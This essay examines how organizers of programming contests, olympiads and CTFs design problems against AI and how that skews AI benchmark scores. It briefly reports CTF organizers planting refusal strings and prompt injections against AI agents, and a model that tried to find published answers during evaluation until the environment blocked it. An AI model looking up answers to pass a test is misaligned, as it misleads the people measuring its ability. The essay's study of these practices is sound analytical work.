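# How anti-AI problem design by contest and exam organizers distorts measured AI capability

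## Why human tests are used to measure AI, and why their organizers resist it

Programming contests, mathematical olympiads, exams and hiring tests exist to sort people by skill, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that guard web pages, to tell people from machines. AI developers now run their models on such tests, and journalists and forecasters treat the results as measures of what AI can do. Some organizers have reacted by choosing or rewriting problems so that current models fail. A low score on an adapted test may reflect the choice of problems as much as any weakness in the model, and anyone who relies on the score has to separate the two.

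An *item* is one problem, question or challenge in a test. The *candidate pool* is all the items the organizers considered for the test, including those they rejected. *Anti-AI design* means choosing, writing or formatting items so that current AI models fail them but people can still solve them. The most direct method is *screening*, in which the organizers run a model, called the *reference model*, on the candidate items and drop or change the ones it solves.

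### The kinds of test

In algorithm contests, participants write programs that compute exact answers to mathematically demanding problems within a time limit. The website Codeforces and its Japanese counterpart AtCoder host live contests, mostly online for individuals. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students.

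In heuristic contests, entrants compete for the best score on an open-ended task. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes the underlying problems as ones for which computers cannot feasibly find the true optimum. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants work on a single problem and receive a provisional ranking during the contest, then a final ranking based on unseen inputs.

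Contestants in mathematical olympiads write proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they get six problems over two days, and experts mark each solution from 0 to 7. In capture-the-flag contests, entrants attack deliberately vulnerable software to recover a hidden string, the "flag". Hiring tests and exams range from timed coding exercises to the SAT. A CAPTCHA requires website visitors to do something that is easy for people but not for bots, such as reading distorted letters, and does not rank them.

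AI systems have reached the top of several of these fields. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Another solved all five problems in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

### What makes a contest attractive to a measurer

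One reason to test AI on human contests is that the problems are new. Models are trained on huge scrapes of the web, so a model may do well on an old problem because its training data included the solution, a fault that researchers call contamination. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard test for models, that runs them on each mathematics competition as soon as its problems come out. The paper reports strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American qualifying exam that had long been online. The benchmark also relies on the organizers' vetting, which can include checking that no similar problem exists.

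Strict grading is another reason to use contest problems. OpenAI, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), called them "objectively gradable" and therefore an ideal testbed for reasoning. A program either passes the hidden tests or fails. Proofs are harder to grade, and Balunovic and colleagues had two human judges grade each one.

Human tests also allow AI systems to be compared with people. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, call the IOI a key benchmark for this comparison. Balunovic and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants.

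Programming sites go further and place everyone on one scale. A *contest rating* is a number that ranks an entrant by results against other rated entrants. On Codeforces, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, set out, an entrant rated *a* should finish ahead of an entrant rated *b* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Two competitors with equal ratings are equally likely to finish ahead of each other, and one with a 400-point lead finishes ahead about ten times in eleven. To rate a model, researchers place its result in the standings of a past contest and find the rating at which an entrant would be expected to finish there. OpenAI used this method to report its progress in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, with ratings of 808 for GPT-4o (the 11th percentile of human competitors), 1673 for o1 (the 89th) and 2724 for an early version of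 o3 (the 99.8th).

Items have ratings too, and an entrant has a 50% chance of solving an item whose rating equals their own (*Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, 2026). Such a rating is one form of *human-anchored difficulty*, which is an item's difficulty as measured by how people do on it or as rated by experts. A cruder form uses only the scoreboard. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) ranked 83 problems from seven contests, contest by contest, according to how many human teams had solved them, and divided each contest's list into thirds.

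Forecasters like contests because the results come on a known date under known rules. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano had raised his figure after looking at past IMO exams. Among people, the ability to solve the hardest problems correlates closely with winning gold, but an AI might win gold because that year's problems happened to suit it.

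That worry applies to every comparison of AI and human test results. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* points out that people and AI systems find problems difficult for different reasons, yet the score needed for a gold medal depends only on how the humans did. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treats a pool of models as a class of synthetic students and compares how hard each question is for them with results from real students, to look for questions that are hard for people but trivial for machines.

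Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the general objection. Test-makers calibrate a human test on a defined human population. Its scores keep their meaning in another group only if the test has measurement invariance, which requires that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of each result on each item, whichever group they belong to. This cannot be assumed to hold between people and models. Anti-AI design deliberately breaks the condition, because organizers look for items on which a person and a model of similar overall strength perform differently.

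### Ranking people and measuring models

Olympiad setters write for humans. According to vEnhance (2024), an IMO grader, in *FrontierMath*, they usually want problems that require a creative idea, take little work once the solver has that idea, and rest on elementary knowledge. The FrontierMath benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems written for AI, keeps the first criterion and reverses the other two. vEnhance thinks this is sensible because a model can use a computer and has been trained on a great deal of text. Problems written for humans and problems written for AI therefore differ even when nobody is trying to defeat a model.

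Organizers turn against the models mostly because of cheating. In early 2025 a Codeforces user, DNR, complained that problem-setters were deliberately avoiding anything AI could solve, and said their only motive was to keep ratings and leaderboards meaningful. A tester who replied had seen many good problems dropped for this reason and had mixed feelings, because the problem sets got worse but the site was doing so little visible policing that problem-setters felt they had to act.

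Cheating with AI can mislead honest entrants during a contest as well as lower their ratings. Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round, blamed AI cheating when a problem worth 4,500 points drew more solutions than one worth 3,000. Many contestants saw the count, assumed the harder problem was easy and skipped problems they might have solved.

Organizers face less pressure to design against AI when a test is proctored. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports that Canada dropped a take-home test on the route to its IMO team after the cutoff for advancing reached a perfect score for the first time. Results on proctored tests had barely changed. CAPTCHA operators face extreme pressure because an item that bots can solve is useless for keeping them out.

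Anyone measuring a skill needs test items that represent it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this content validity, which requires the tasks to cover all the important aspects of what they measure. If programming skill includes recognizing a standard technique and applying it cleanly, some items should require that, even if models solve them easily.

A hypothetical example shows how the two aims conflict. A setter needs three items for an online contest and has ten candidate items. Each is solvable by half of the honest contestants, and a popular model solves seven of the ten.

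Suppose a setter has a pool of ten problems, of which a model can solve seven and an honest contestant solves five on average. If the setter draws three at random, the model will solve 2.1 of them on average, or 70%, which is a fair estimate of its success on the whole pool. But a contestant who secretly copies from the model will also average 2.1, and so will tend to rank above an honest one, who averages 1.5. If the setter instead screens the problems and uses the three that the model missed, a contestant who copies will score zero, honest contestants will still average 1.5, and the ranking will be sound again. However, the model will also score zero, which understates its success rate on the pool by 70 percentage points.

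Supervision removes the conflict, because the random draw then serves both purposes. Real models are also less consistent than the invented one. Zheng and colleagues ran the same models three times on the same eight contests, and one model's average rating fell from 1832 to 1503 between the first and second runs because it had solved different problems. A *fresh run*, meaning a model's new attempt at items already selected, separate from the attempts used to select them, may therefore score above zero even when the reference model failed every item during screening.

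Many Codeforces regulars think making problems AI-resistant is not worth the effort. DNR argued that problems that stump AI would become harder to write and less pleasant to solve as models improved, and one author replied that they regretted rejecting "countless problems" because GPT could solve them. Others in the thread said they enjoyed the new style.

### Four practices that are easy to confuse

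Making items harder differs from anti-AI design because it lowers people's scores as well as models'. The Decoder reports that Problem E of AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final delayed OpenAI's system for hours and that no human finalist solved it. A model can fail on such a problem because it is hard, even if nobody designed the problem to defeat AI.

When anti-AI design works, a problem's difficulty, as measured by human performance, stays roughly the same while models' success rate falls. But it may not work. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers of AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final chose a problem meant to help humans, and OpenAI's system won easily. A setter who rejects stale problems as a matter of taste may also end up with much the same set as one who screens out problems AI can solve. One commenter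 under DNR's post, who denied ever trying to write anti-AI problems, said that many of the problems AI can solve are simply bad ones.

A contest's ban on AI use applies to contestants and is not evidence either way about how the organizers chose the problems. Codeforces forbids language models in its rounds, but its rules don't require problem setters or coordinators to make problems AI-proof, according to Um_nik, a coordinator. Um_nik had never rejected a problem because AI could solve it, though other coordinators may have, as commenters on the site alleged.

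Benchmark makers try to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test problems in training. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI used contests held after the model's training data ended, and according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), the earlier benchmark LiveCodeBench took the same approach. *Idea First, Code Later* used problems from regional contests and university exams that the big contest sites do not host. Other benchmark makers keep their problems private. These measures remove a source of inflated scores, whereas anti-AI design lowers scores, and a single contest can involve both. Benchmark makers who use new contests to avoid contamination leave the choice of problems to the organizers, some of whom have been screening problems against AI.

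### What to ask about a score

In 2022, a commenter under Christiano's post doubted that the IMO committee would care much whether its problems were hard for machines. In 2025, Epoch AI thought it possible that the problem authors would put some effort into defeating publicly available systems, but added that this might be difficult against unreleased ones.

If organizers did adapt a test to resist AI, how far that moved the score depends on the reference model they tried the problems on and on its *elicitation*, meaning the prompt, thinking time, tools and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o1-ioi system scored 213 points on the 2024 IOI problems with the regulation 50 submissions per problem, and 362, just over the line for gold, with 10,000. An organizer who tries only one lazy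 prompt may keep problems that the same model could have solved, and a commenter under DNR's post suspected many Codeforces problem setters of doing this.

A forecaster also has to ask whether the trend in scores remains after correcting for screening. If organizers screen each year's test against that year's best model, scores can stay flat while the models improve. One remedy is a *frozen item set*, which researchers give unchanged to successive models so that scores are comparable over time. The other is *linking*, which uses shared items or test-takers to put scores from different tests on one scale. Contest ratings already do this roughly through the human entrants, but the scale is unreliable for models even without screening. Zheng and colleagues rated the same model, DeepSeek v3.1, at 2070 on contests from Codeforces' second division and at 948 on contests from its fourth and easiest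 division.

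## How to tell whether a problem set was designed against AI

Before correcting a score for anti-AI design, a reader has to find out whether the contest had any. Organizers can screen out problems that a model solves, favor a style of problem that models handle badly, change the format, or keep the problems as they are and change the rules. These methods leave different traces, some of which also appear in contests whose organizers never thought about AI.

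### What organizers change, and the traces it leaves

Screening is the hardest to spot, because nobody outside the organizing team sees the rejected problems, and the remaining set can look ordinary. The only clue, if there is one, is a remark by someone involved, usually in the contest announcement, in the editorial (the solutions that authors publish afterwards) or in the comments below either. Under DNR's post on Codeforces, for example, a tester described authors "coming up with problems until one doesn't get solved by o1", which identifies both the method and the reference model.

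A shift toward ad hoc problems can be a sign that a set was designed against AI. According to DNR, the problems that AI was bad at in early 2025 were mostly "ad-hoc problems that require multiple observations". An ad hoc problem has no standard algorithm, so the solver has to notice several small facts specific to it. One commenter cited the second problem of a recent round, which they found artificial. The solver sees that an answer of 2 is reachable in all but one special case, then works out when 1 is reachable. But the same commenter pointed out that AtCoder's harder contests had some of the best problems anywhere and that AI still couldn't solve most of them, so a set can also be hard for AI because its authors are good.

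Changes of format are easier to see. An organizer can set a task in an unfamiliar programming language, put essential information in a diagram, or make entrants interact with a simulated world instead of handing in one answer. Comparing this year's problems with last year's will usually reveal such changes. Hidden text aimed at models is a little harder to find, because the reader has to inspect the original page or file. In *More ideas to combat cheating*, Codeforces user christopherbitti9 (2025) suggested planting one or two trap problems in each contest, with complex diagrams or hidden messages meant to make language models fail, and then investigating suspicious accounts that got stuck on them. This was a proposal to the site's founder and isn't evidence that any round contained such traps.

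Rule changes are the best documented, because organizers have to tell the entrants. The rules vary considerably between contests. *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs* (arvindr9, 2025) reports that in August 2025 AtCoder let contestants use autocomplete and translate problem statements, while the USA Computing Olympiad banned all AI and autocomplete. Canada's decision to drop its take-home olympiad test was also a rule change, and did not alter the problems on its supervised tests.

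Some rules do affect a model's score directly. *FAIR*, an interview study of competitive programming (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), includes an example from a problem-setter who had judged at an offline ICPC final. A leading company had entered an unreleased model as a team. Contestants use the scoreboard to decide what to try next, and the organizers didn't want the model's results to steer them to the wrong problems, so they negotiated a two-hour restriction during which it could attempt only problems that humans had already solved. The model finished near the bottom, with 1 problem out of 13. The restriction probably explains little of that score, because ICPC contests last five hours and the model had the other three to try the rest. Still, comparing its score with the human teams' scores means comparing entrants under different rules.

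### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The best evidence would be a published log of every candidate problem, showing which model the organizers ran on it, with what prompt and how many times, and whether they then dropped it. Readers could use such a log to estimate how much the screening changed the score, but nobody in the 2025 Codeforces threads produced one.

The next strongest evidence is a setter's statement about their own contest. An admission deserves more weight than a denial, because setters gain little by admitting that they discarded good problems. A denial is usually about intent, and a set can be hard for AI without anyone intending it. Testers' statements are slightly weaker evidence, because testers may know that a problem was removed without knowing all the reasons.

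An accurate news report can still omit details needed to measure how the choice of problem affected AI's results. For instance, Understanding AI's article on AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final states that the organizers wanted a problem that would help humans, but not which other problems they considered or whether they tested a model on the one they chose.

Inference from style is the weakest evidence, and some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose that organizers screened 30% of a site's rounds, that 80% of the screened rounds look heavy on ad hoc problems, and that 50% of the unscreened ones do too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an ad hoc-looking round was screened is

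(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41%,

up from 30%. Now suppose that the authors of one screened round in five say publicly that they screened, and that someone wrongly says so about one unscreened round in a hundred. A public statement then raises the chance from 30% to about 90%. Silence lowers it only to about 26%, so a reader who finds no statement has learned very little.

Model results are better evidence of anti-AI design than the style of the problems. An evaluator can run the same model on problems from the suspect contest and on problems that people find equally hard from contests with no sign of adaptation to AI. A lower success rate on the suspect contest's problems suggests that they were designed against AI.

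Contamination and cheating can both spoil this comparison. Pan and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022, possibly because it had memorized older ones. Someone could easily mistake that drop for anti-AI design, so all the items should be newer than the model's training data. Cheating distorts the human results. Um_nik warned contestants that a high solve count may reflect a problem's difficulty for a language model more than for a person. If many contestants cheat with AI, the problems it can solve will look easier for humans than they are, so results from supervised contests are safer.

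### The Codeforces dispute of 2025

In a post from about February 2025, DNR argued that setters should write problems for human enjoyment and ignore cheaters. DNR assumed that many setters were already designing problems against AI. If models kept improving, DNR argued, they would eventually have no weaknesses left to exploit, and setters would have made contests less enjoyable for years without any benefit. If models stalled, they would still do so at a high level (DNR guessed a rating of at least 2300), where most contestants could gain by cheating.

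The replies are more useful as evidence because some came from people who had written or tested problems. The author who regretted rejecting "countless problems" explained that the policy had been realistic when GPT-4o was the model to beat, but that o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had changed the situation. The tester had seen good problems rejected in "some recent rounds". But another commenter wrote that "we" had never tried to make problems anti-GPT. Someone answered that there had obviously been an attempt to reject GPT-solvable problems before the site restricted AI use (on 14 September 2024, according to Pan and colleagues).

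These accounts can all be true, because Codeforces rounds come from many teams and one team's denial doesn't show what another team does. The two first-hand reports of rejections are the strongest evidence, though neither witness named a round. The tester's reference to o1 suggests that the practice continued after the new rule, since OpenAI first previewed that model in the same week as the rule.

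It is harder to say when the practice faded. In about April 2025 another user, djm03178, was still asking contestants to stop demanding LLM-proof problems. They argued that setters already lost many ideas to concerns about quality, duplication and balance, and that filtering out whatever a model could solve would leave only a few types of problem. A commenter there said that setters used to reject good problems that AI could solve but had since stopped. DNR implicitly disagreed. Returning to the thread in about September, they wrote that setters had first given up on protecting the easiest problem of a second-division round from AI and promised to protect the next one, then had given up on that one too, and now hoped only to protect most of the problems after the fourth.

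The argument resumed that autumn in the comments on Um_nik's post. One commenter said that some coordinators, who vet and approve proposed problems, still rejected problems for not being AI-proof, citing interesting ideas for the third problem of second-division rounds. Someone replied that this was false and one to two years out of date. A coordinator also replied that they couldn't answer for colleagues but had never rejected a problem for that reason, and wouldn't know which problems were AI-proof.

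Screening therefore did happen on Codeforces up to early 2025, and the complaints mostly concern the easier half of second-division rounds. It was probably less common by the end of 2025, but the evidence for this is a few commenters who contradict each other. Anyone using a model's rating from a batch of rounds in that period should assume that the batch mixes screened and unscreened sets. Hundreds of users voted for DNR's and djm03178's posts, which shows that many of them disliked anti-AI problems, but the votes can't be used to estimate how common such problems were.

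### What problem-setters told interviewers

Pan and colleagues interviewed 37 people between May and August 2025, seven of them problem-setters, all current or former contestants. The setters described a similar routine. They come up with an idea and check it for novelty, draft the statement, prove and code the solution, build the test data, prepare solutions in other languages, and have a few outsiders try the problem. None of them used a model to come up with ideas, but several ran one on the finished problem before release, and the study found that this was becoming normal.

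They used the results differently. Three of the seven would not release an easy or teaching contest until they had replaced any task that a model solved instantly. Two others thought that stopping AI on easy tasks was the platform's job. One of those two still tested hard problems on a model, for fear that an early AI solution to a top problem would mislead honest contestants, as happened in Um_nik's round. A coordinator of beginner contests generated sample AI solutions to help recognize cheaters on the scoreboard.

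An organizer who mentions trying problems on a model has not necessarily screened them. In a contest announcement, "we tested the problems on the latest models" could mean that the organizer removed or changed the problems the models solved, or that it left them as they were.

The interviews also give some support to DNR's remarks about style, at least for easy problems. Three setters said that these problems have shifted from applying a known template to "short reasoning", in which the author adds a small abstraction or a twist. They wanted to keep the problems useful to beginners while making them less easy for models.

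Seven setters are too few to estimate how common any of this is. The researchers recruited them through the Codeforces forum, X and Reddit, then through personal referrals, and kept them anonymous, so their testimony can't be linked to particular contests. The testimony counts against the claim that setters had stopped by April, because three were still requiring problems to be AI-resistant before release that summer. But those three may not have been writing for Codeforces.

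### Olympiads

Olympiads need separate treatment because their organizers had good reasons to avoid familiar problems long before language models existed. At the IMO, the national coaches meet to choose the paper, and one of their main tasks is to remove any problem that resembles one from an earlier competition, however obscure. This protects contestants who haven't seen the earlier problem. It also handicaps a model that depends on recalling similar solutions, whether or not the organizers had models in mind.

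The IOI's *ISC procedures and policies*, the working rules of the committee that picks its programming tasks, contain a similar preference. The committee first removes clearly unsuitable proposals, including textbook problems. It then grades the rest on several criteria, including how creative the expected solution is, where low novelty is "a strong signal for not selecting a task". This leaves few routine tasks, which a reader might mistake for evidence of screening against AI. The committee measures difficulty by the number of perfect scores it expects from human contestants.

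Even trying out problems before a contest is an old practice. *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes* (Chen, 2020) describes how an American proof olympiad chooses six problems from a pool of proposals with the help of volunteers who attempt them. If such an olympiad quietly had a model attempt the problems too, the finished test might look no different.

There is no known public record of the IMO or any national olympiad screening its problems against models in 2025 or 2026. The committees deliberate in private, so this is only weak evidence that they don't. But they have little reason to screen, because supervised contestants can't consult a model. DNR predicted in early 2025 that offline olympiads would keep writing problems for people and that a "weird gap" might open between their problems and those of online contests.

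AI systems may fail a problem because it is very hard, even if nobody designed it against AI. At the 2025 IMO, leading AI systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cites the problems' ratings on a difficulty scale kept by the olympiad coach Evan Chen. Five of the six rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached in that time, and most people fail problems that hard too. Epoch AI attributed the lack of problems between these two levels to bad luck.

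ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported that AI systems from Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. If the committee privately tried to choose problems that AI couldn't solve, it failed against the best systems.

### Security contests

Organizers of capture-the-flag contests have tried more openly to stop AI. They had reason to, since by 2026 entrants in open online events could set an AI agent to work on every challenge at once and, after an hour, work on whatever was left themselves.

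*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who competed for a top international team until the end of 2025, describes organizers' countermeasures against AI and calls them "temporary friction at best". Organizers added strings of text meant to make a model refuse to continue, planted instructions to mislead it (prompt injection), and built challenges on technology released after the models' training data ended. But newer coding agents mostly ignored the refusal strings, models got better at noticing planted instructions, and web search let them read about the new technology.

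These tricks leave traces in the challenge files, which helps anyone interpreting a score. They also become outdated quickly. A model that failed because of a refusal string may have had all the skill it needed to solve the challenge, and its successor may ignore the string.

Challenges hostile to agents were often "guessy, overengineered, or unpleasant for humans too", according to the essay. A guessy challenge makes players guess what the author had in mind. Human solve counts can show whether people's success fell along with the models', but only if the people weren't using agents themselves, which is now a large assumption in open online events.

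*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) presents a similar view from the organizers' side. Debono works at OtterSec, a security company that runs and sponsors contests, and complains of spending months on a novel challenge that a model released the day before the event solved in one attempt. Debono argues that writing harder challenges only starts an unwinnable race with the AI companies. OtterSec therefore offered $100,000 to organizers willing to try other formats. Neither the announcement nor the essay gives solve rates for the same models with and without a countermeasure, and both are advocacy, but they agree that the countermeasures worked only briefly.

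Some of the remedies Debono lists would change a model's score without changing the challenges. KalmarCTF and LakeCTF used a steeper scoring curve, so one challenge that only humans solve can decide the contest. Suppose nine challenges are worth 50 points each and a tenth is worth 500. An agent that solves the nine has 90% of the solves but 47% of the points. Under such a rule, the number of challenges solved is a much better guide to the agent's ability than its points or rank.

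Other remedies alter the task. Debono lists on-site events with hardware challenges, live rounds without AI, and contests in which entrants play against each other. In June 2026 Debono ran a contest of the last kind, built around a first-person shooter. Teams had to work out how the game and its network protocol worked, then write cheats and bots to beat other players. Debono thought the leaderboard measured each team's effort well, but could not see how to apply the idea to other contest categories, such as web security and cryptography, and disliked how much strategic gaming it introduced. Entrants could use AI, and the aim was to leave room for human decisions to matter. A low placing for an AI entrant would mean that others had played better, but would not show which hacking tasks the AI was unable to do.

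### A checklist for any contest

1. Note whether entrants compete online or under supervision, and what they could gain by cheating. This establishes a motive for adaptation and nothing more.

2. Search the announcement, the editorial and the comments for the names of models that were current at the time. Testers sometimes say more than authors.

3. For each statement, write down who made it, when, and about which contest. A remark about "recent rounds" supports a suspicion about a period and can't settle the case of one round.

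4. Find out what happened to the items that the model solved. If the organizers dropped or rewrote them, that was screening. If they only reordered the set or prepared to catch cheats, the choice of items was unaffected.

5. Open the original problem files and not somebody's transcript of them. Look for hidden text, information that appears only in images, unfamiliar languages and interactive tasks, then check whether earlier editions had them too.

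6. Read the rules and the scoring formula for that year, including any special conditions for AI entrants. Count solved items as well as points.

7. Where the data allow, compare the model's success on items of equal human-anchored difficulty from this contest and from supervised ones, using only items newer than its training data.

8. Look for an ordinary explanation, such as a long-standing rule about novelty, an unusually hard paper or a setter's taste.

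9. Give the contest a grade and keep it next to the score. "Documented" requires a log or a statement by the people who chose the items. "Reported" means that a journalist or another outsider says so, and "suspected" that there is only a general practice or a style to go on. A second-division Codeforces round from early 2025 whose authors said nothing would be "suspected". The 2026 IMO would be "no evidence".

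## How to check the organizers' own test of the model

In January 2025, a few weeks before DNR's complaint, the main setter of Codeforces Round 1000 (Div. 2), chromate00, posted an "Anti-LLM Evaluation Report". It was close to a full screening log, following the problems through testing and giving the results of OpenAI's o1 on almost every version. Within hours, a reader ran o1 on the finished problems and got very different results.

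### The setter's log

The round had six problems, A to F, in rising order of difficulty. Of the problems in the first draft, o1 solved only C. The setter thought this would give cheaters too large an advantage, and found it odd that o1 could solve C but not A.

Only B remained unchanged by the end of testing, though most of the changes had nothing to do with AI. Testers found A and E too hard for their positions, D resembled an old problem from Google's Code Jam contest, and F had solutions that the setters hadn't foreseen. C had to be replaced because o1 could solve it, and finding a substitute was very hard. The testers disliked the first one. The setter then came up with another and was surprised when o1 failed on it. A harder version of the original C became the new D, and o1 failed on that too. o1 could solve the new A, but the setter accepted that.

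The setter also asked rewhile, a user who knew more about prompting, to try o1 on the revised set. o1 solved A but failed all eleven attempts at B, four at C, two at D and one at E. After a last change that made A easier for people, the setter estimated that o1 would score 498 points in the contest. That corresponded to a rating of 911, which is 762 below the 1673 that OpenAI had claimed.

The swaps did not reduce the number of problems o1 solved, which was one of six in both the first draft and the final set. The low rating therefore depends mostly on whether o1 really couldn't solve the other five. For problem E, the log records only one failed attempt, by rewhile, although chromate00 later wrote that the team had checked "multiple times". The log was written partly from memory and leaves out some minor changes.

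The two ratings also came from different kinds of tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's 1673 came from simulated contests in Codeforces' first division. OpenAI had trained o1 to run and correct its own code while working on a problem, and a member of its reasoning team told Codeforces users that the model could make up to ten submissions per problem. The setter compared that result with one second-division round and, for problem E, one recorded attempt.

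### The retest

The reader, whom another commenter calls beaaaan, replied soon after the first comments appeared. They reported that o1 had solved problems A, D and E in one try each but had failed two tries at B and three at C. An update soon added C to the solved problems, and a further comment in an early copy of chromate00's thread adds B.

| Problem | rewhile's test before the contest | beaaaan's retest after it |
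|---|---|---|
| A | solved (an earlier version) | solved, first try |
| B | 11 failures | solved, after at least 2 failures |
| C | 4 failures | solved, after at least 3 failures |
| D | 2 failures | solved, first try |
| E | 1 failure | solved, first try |
| F, easy version | 2 failures | not tried at first report |
| F, hard version | 1 failure | no result given |

Solving A to E meant performing at a rating above 2200, by beaaaan's estimate. This is probably a little high, because Codeforces deducts points for wrong submissions and o1 had made several on B and C. Even so, two people testing what they believed was the same model on the same problems arrived at ratings of 911 and over 2200, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and o1 in OpenAI's own ratings.

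### Why the results differed

beaaaan blamed the prompt. Theirs told o1 twice to think thoroughly, asked it to make sure the program was correct and fast enough, and ended by telling it to use more reasoning tokens and not give up. With a plain request, they said, o1 didn't think for long for them either. The setter replied that this prompt was mostly copied from rewhile's, or very similar to it, and so couldn't explain the difference. The log includes no transcripts that would let anyone check.

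Later experiments suggest that wording usually has a modest effect. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, tested nine prompt styles on GPT-5.5, nine times each. After correction for multiple tests, style had a significant effect on one of three IOI tasks, where average scores ranged from 58 to 79 out of 100. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found no prompt that reliably beat the standard one. One alternative scored 41 on its first run, above the standard prompt's average of 39.3, but only 38 and 34 on the next two. Neither study separately tested an instruction to keep thinking, which may matter more than style.

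In beaaaan's video, o1 worked for 7 minutes 27 seconds, while the setter's testers had never seen it think for more than two minutes. Another reader copied most of beaaaan's prompt, tried E, and got a wrong solution in under ten seconds. That reader withdrew the comparison after someone suggested that OpenAI was giving their account a weaker model, and they agreed after comparing it with videos of others. The remaining evidence that thinking time mattered is the difference between two minutes and seven, and the longer time could itself be a sign of a different version.

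The setter wondered whether beaaaan had o1-pro, a more expensive version, but beaaaan said no and reported fairly consistent results from two ordinary paid accounts. Two people can still get different performance from models with the same name, because providers can run a model in different ways. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model's single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI fell from 59.4% to 52.8% when the model's numbers were stored at lower precision to make it run faster. The thread doesn't show whether something similar had happened to the testers' o1.

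Chance could explain much of the difference on D and E, since a model that solves a problem half the time will fail a single attempt half the time. It is a less plausible explanation for B, unless o1 could solve that problem only rarely. Over the four problems from B to E, rewhile recorded 18 failures and no successes, while beaaaan recorded at least five failures and four successes. Those totals may overstate how systematic the difference was, because the setter was trying to replace problems o1 could solve, so the final set was bound to look bad for o1 in the testers' records. It is also unclear whether the eleven failures on B came from separate conversations. If rewhile kept asking for corrections in one conversation, o1 may have been stuck on one wrong idea, and the eleven attempts would be much weaker evidence than eleven fresh ones.

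The log did contain a warning about C, where o1 made the first observation correctly but then went wrong by checking too few cases. A commenter who had tested many rounds distinguished between a model that never finds the idea and one that finds it but fails to get a program accepted. They called the second kind of failure dangerous for a setter, because another prompt or a bit of luck may be enough for the model to succeed. They added that no testing team can reproduce a live contest, where many cheaters try different models and prompts.

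The retest is weakened by its timing, because it came after the contest, when people could already have posted solutions online. One commenter asked whether o1 might have used them. Another answered that a model's weights don't change while people use it. That rules out learning from the contest, but o1 could still have looked up an answer. beaaaan mentioned only default settings. Looking up answers is a serious concern with newer models, especially at high effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find published answers online on 9.1% of software tasks at low effort and 68.2% at very high effort, although the test environment blocked the attempts.

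The setter also had some evidence from the contest itself, where some contestants who seemed to have used o1 finished close to its expected rating. Online solutions can't have affected those results, but the setter was guessing who had used o1, and nobody knows how they prompted it.

We can't tell from the public record which of these causes mattered most. Unless o1 looked up the answers, the retest disproves the claim that it couldn't solve D and E, because one success is enough to disprove it. The 911 rating is best read as a measure of o1 as the setter's team ran it.

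### How much elicitation matters

The setter, chromate00, also changed their assessment of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model of the time. They first described the round as about 100% proof against R1, but later reported that it had solved B after seeing a counterexample, C after getting a list of earlier approaches and their verdicts, and D after being told that its program was too slow. It still failed to solve E, and failed to solve the easy version of F in 20 tries. Whether R1 "could solve" B, C and D depends on whether such feedback is allowed. Contestants learn that a submission was wrong or too slow, but the judge doesn't give them a counterexample during the contest.

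Ficek and colleagues measured the combined effect of more attempts and feedback on the six problems of the 2025 IOI. Their smaller model scored 291 out of 600 with one attempt per problem. They then let it generate up to 200 programs per problem, submit ten different ones, see the scores and try again, for five rounds. Its score rose to 468, past the gold threshold of 438, while staying within the contest's limit of 50 submissions. Their larger model's score rose from 304 to 502.

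The extra attempts also changed how the two models compared. The larger model was 13 points ahead with a single attempt, 17 behind after the first round of submissions and 34 ahead after the fifth. An organizer who gives each model only one attempt may therefore underestimate how much more one of them would help a persistent cheater.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also raises the score a lot, even without feedback. The organizers of the competition that Nitarach entered found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 78% on 15 harder problems from an American mathematics tournament, but solved all but one at least once.

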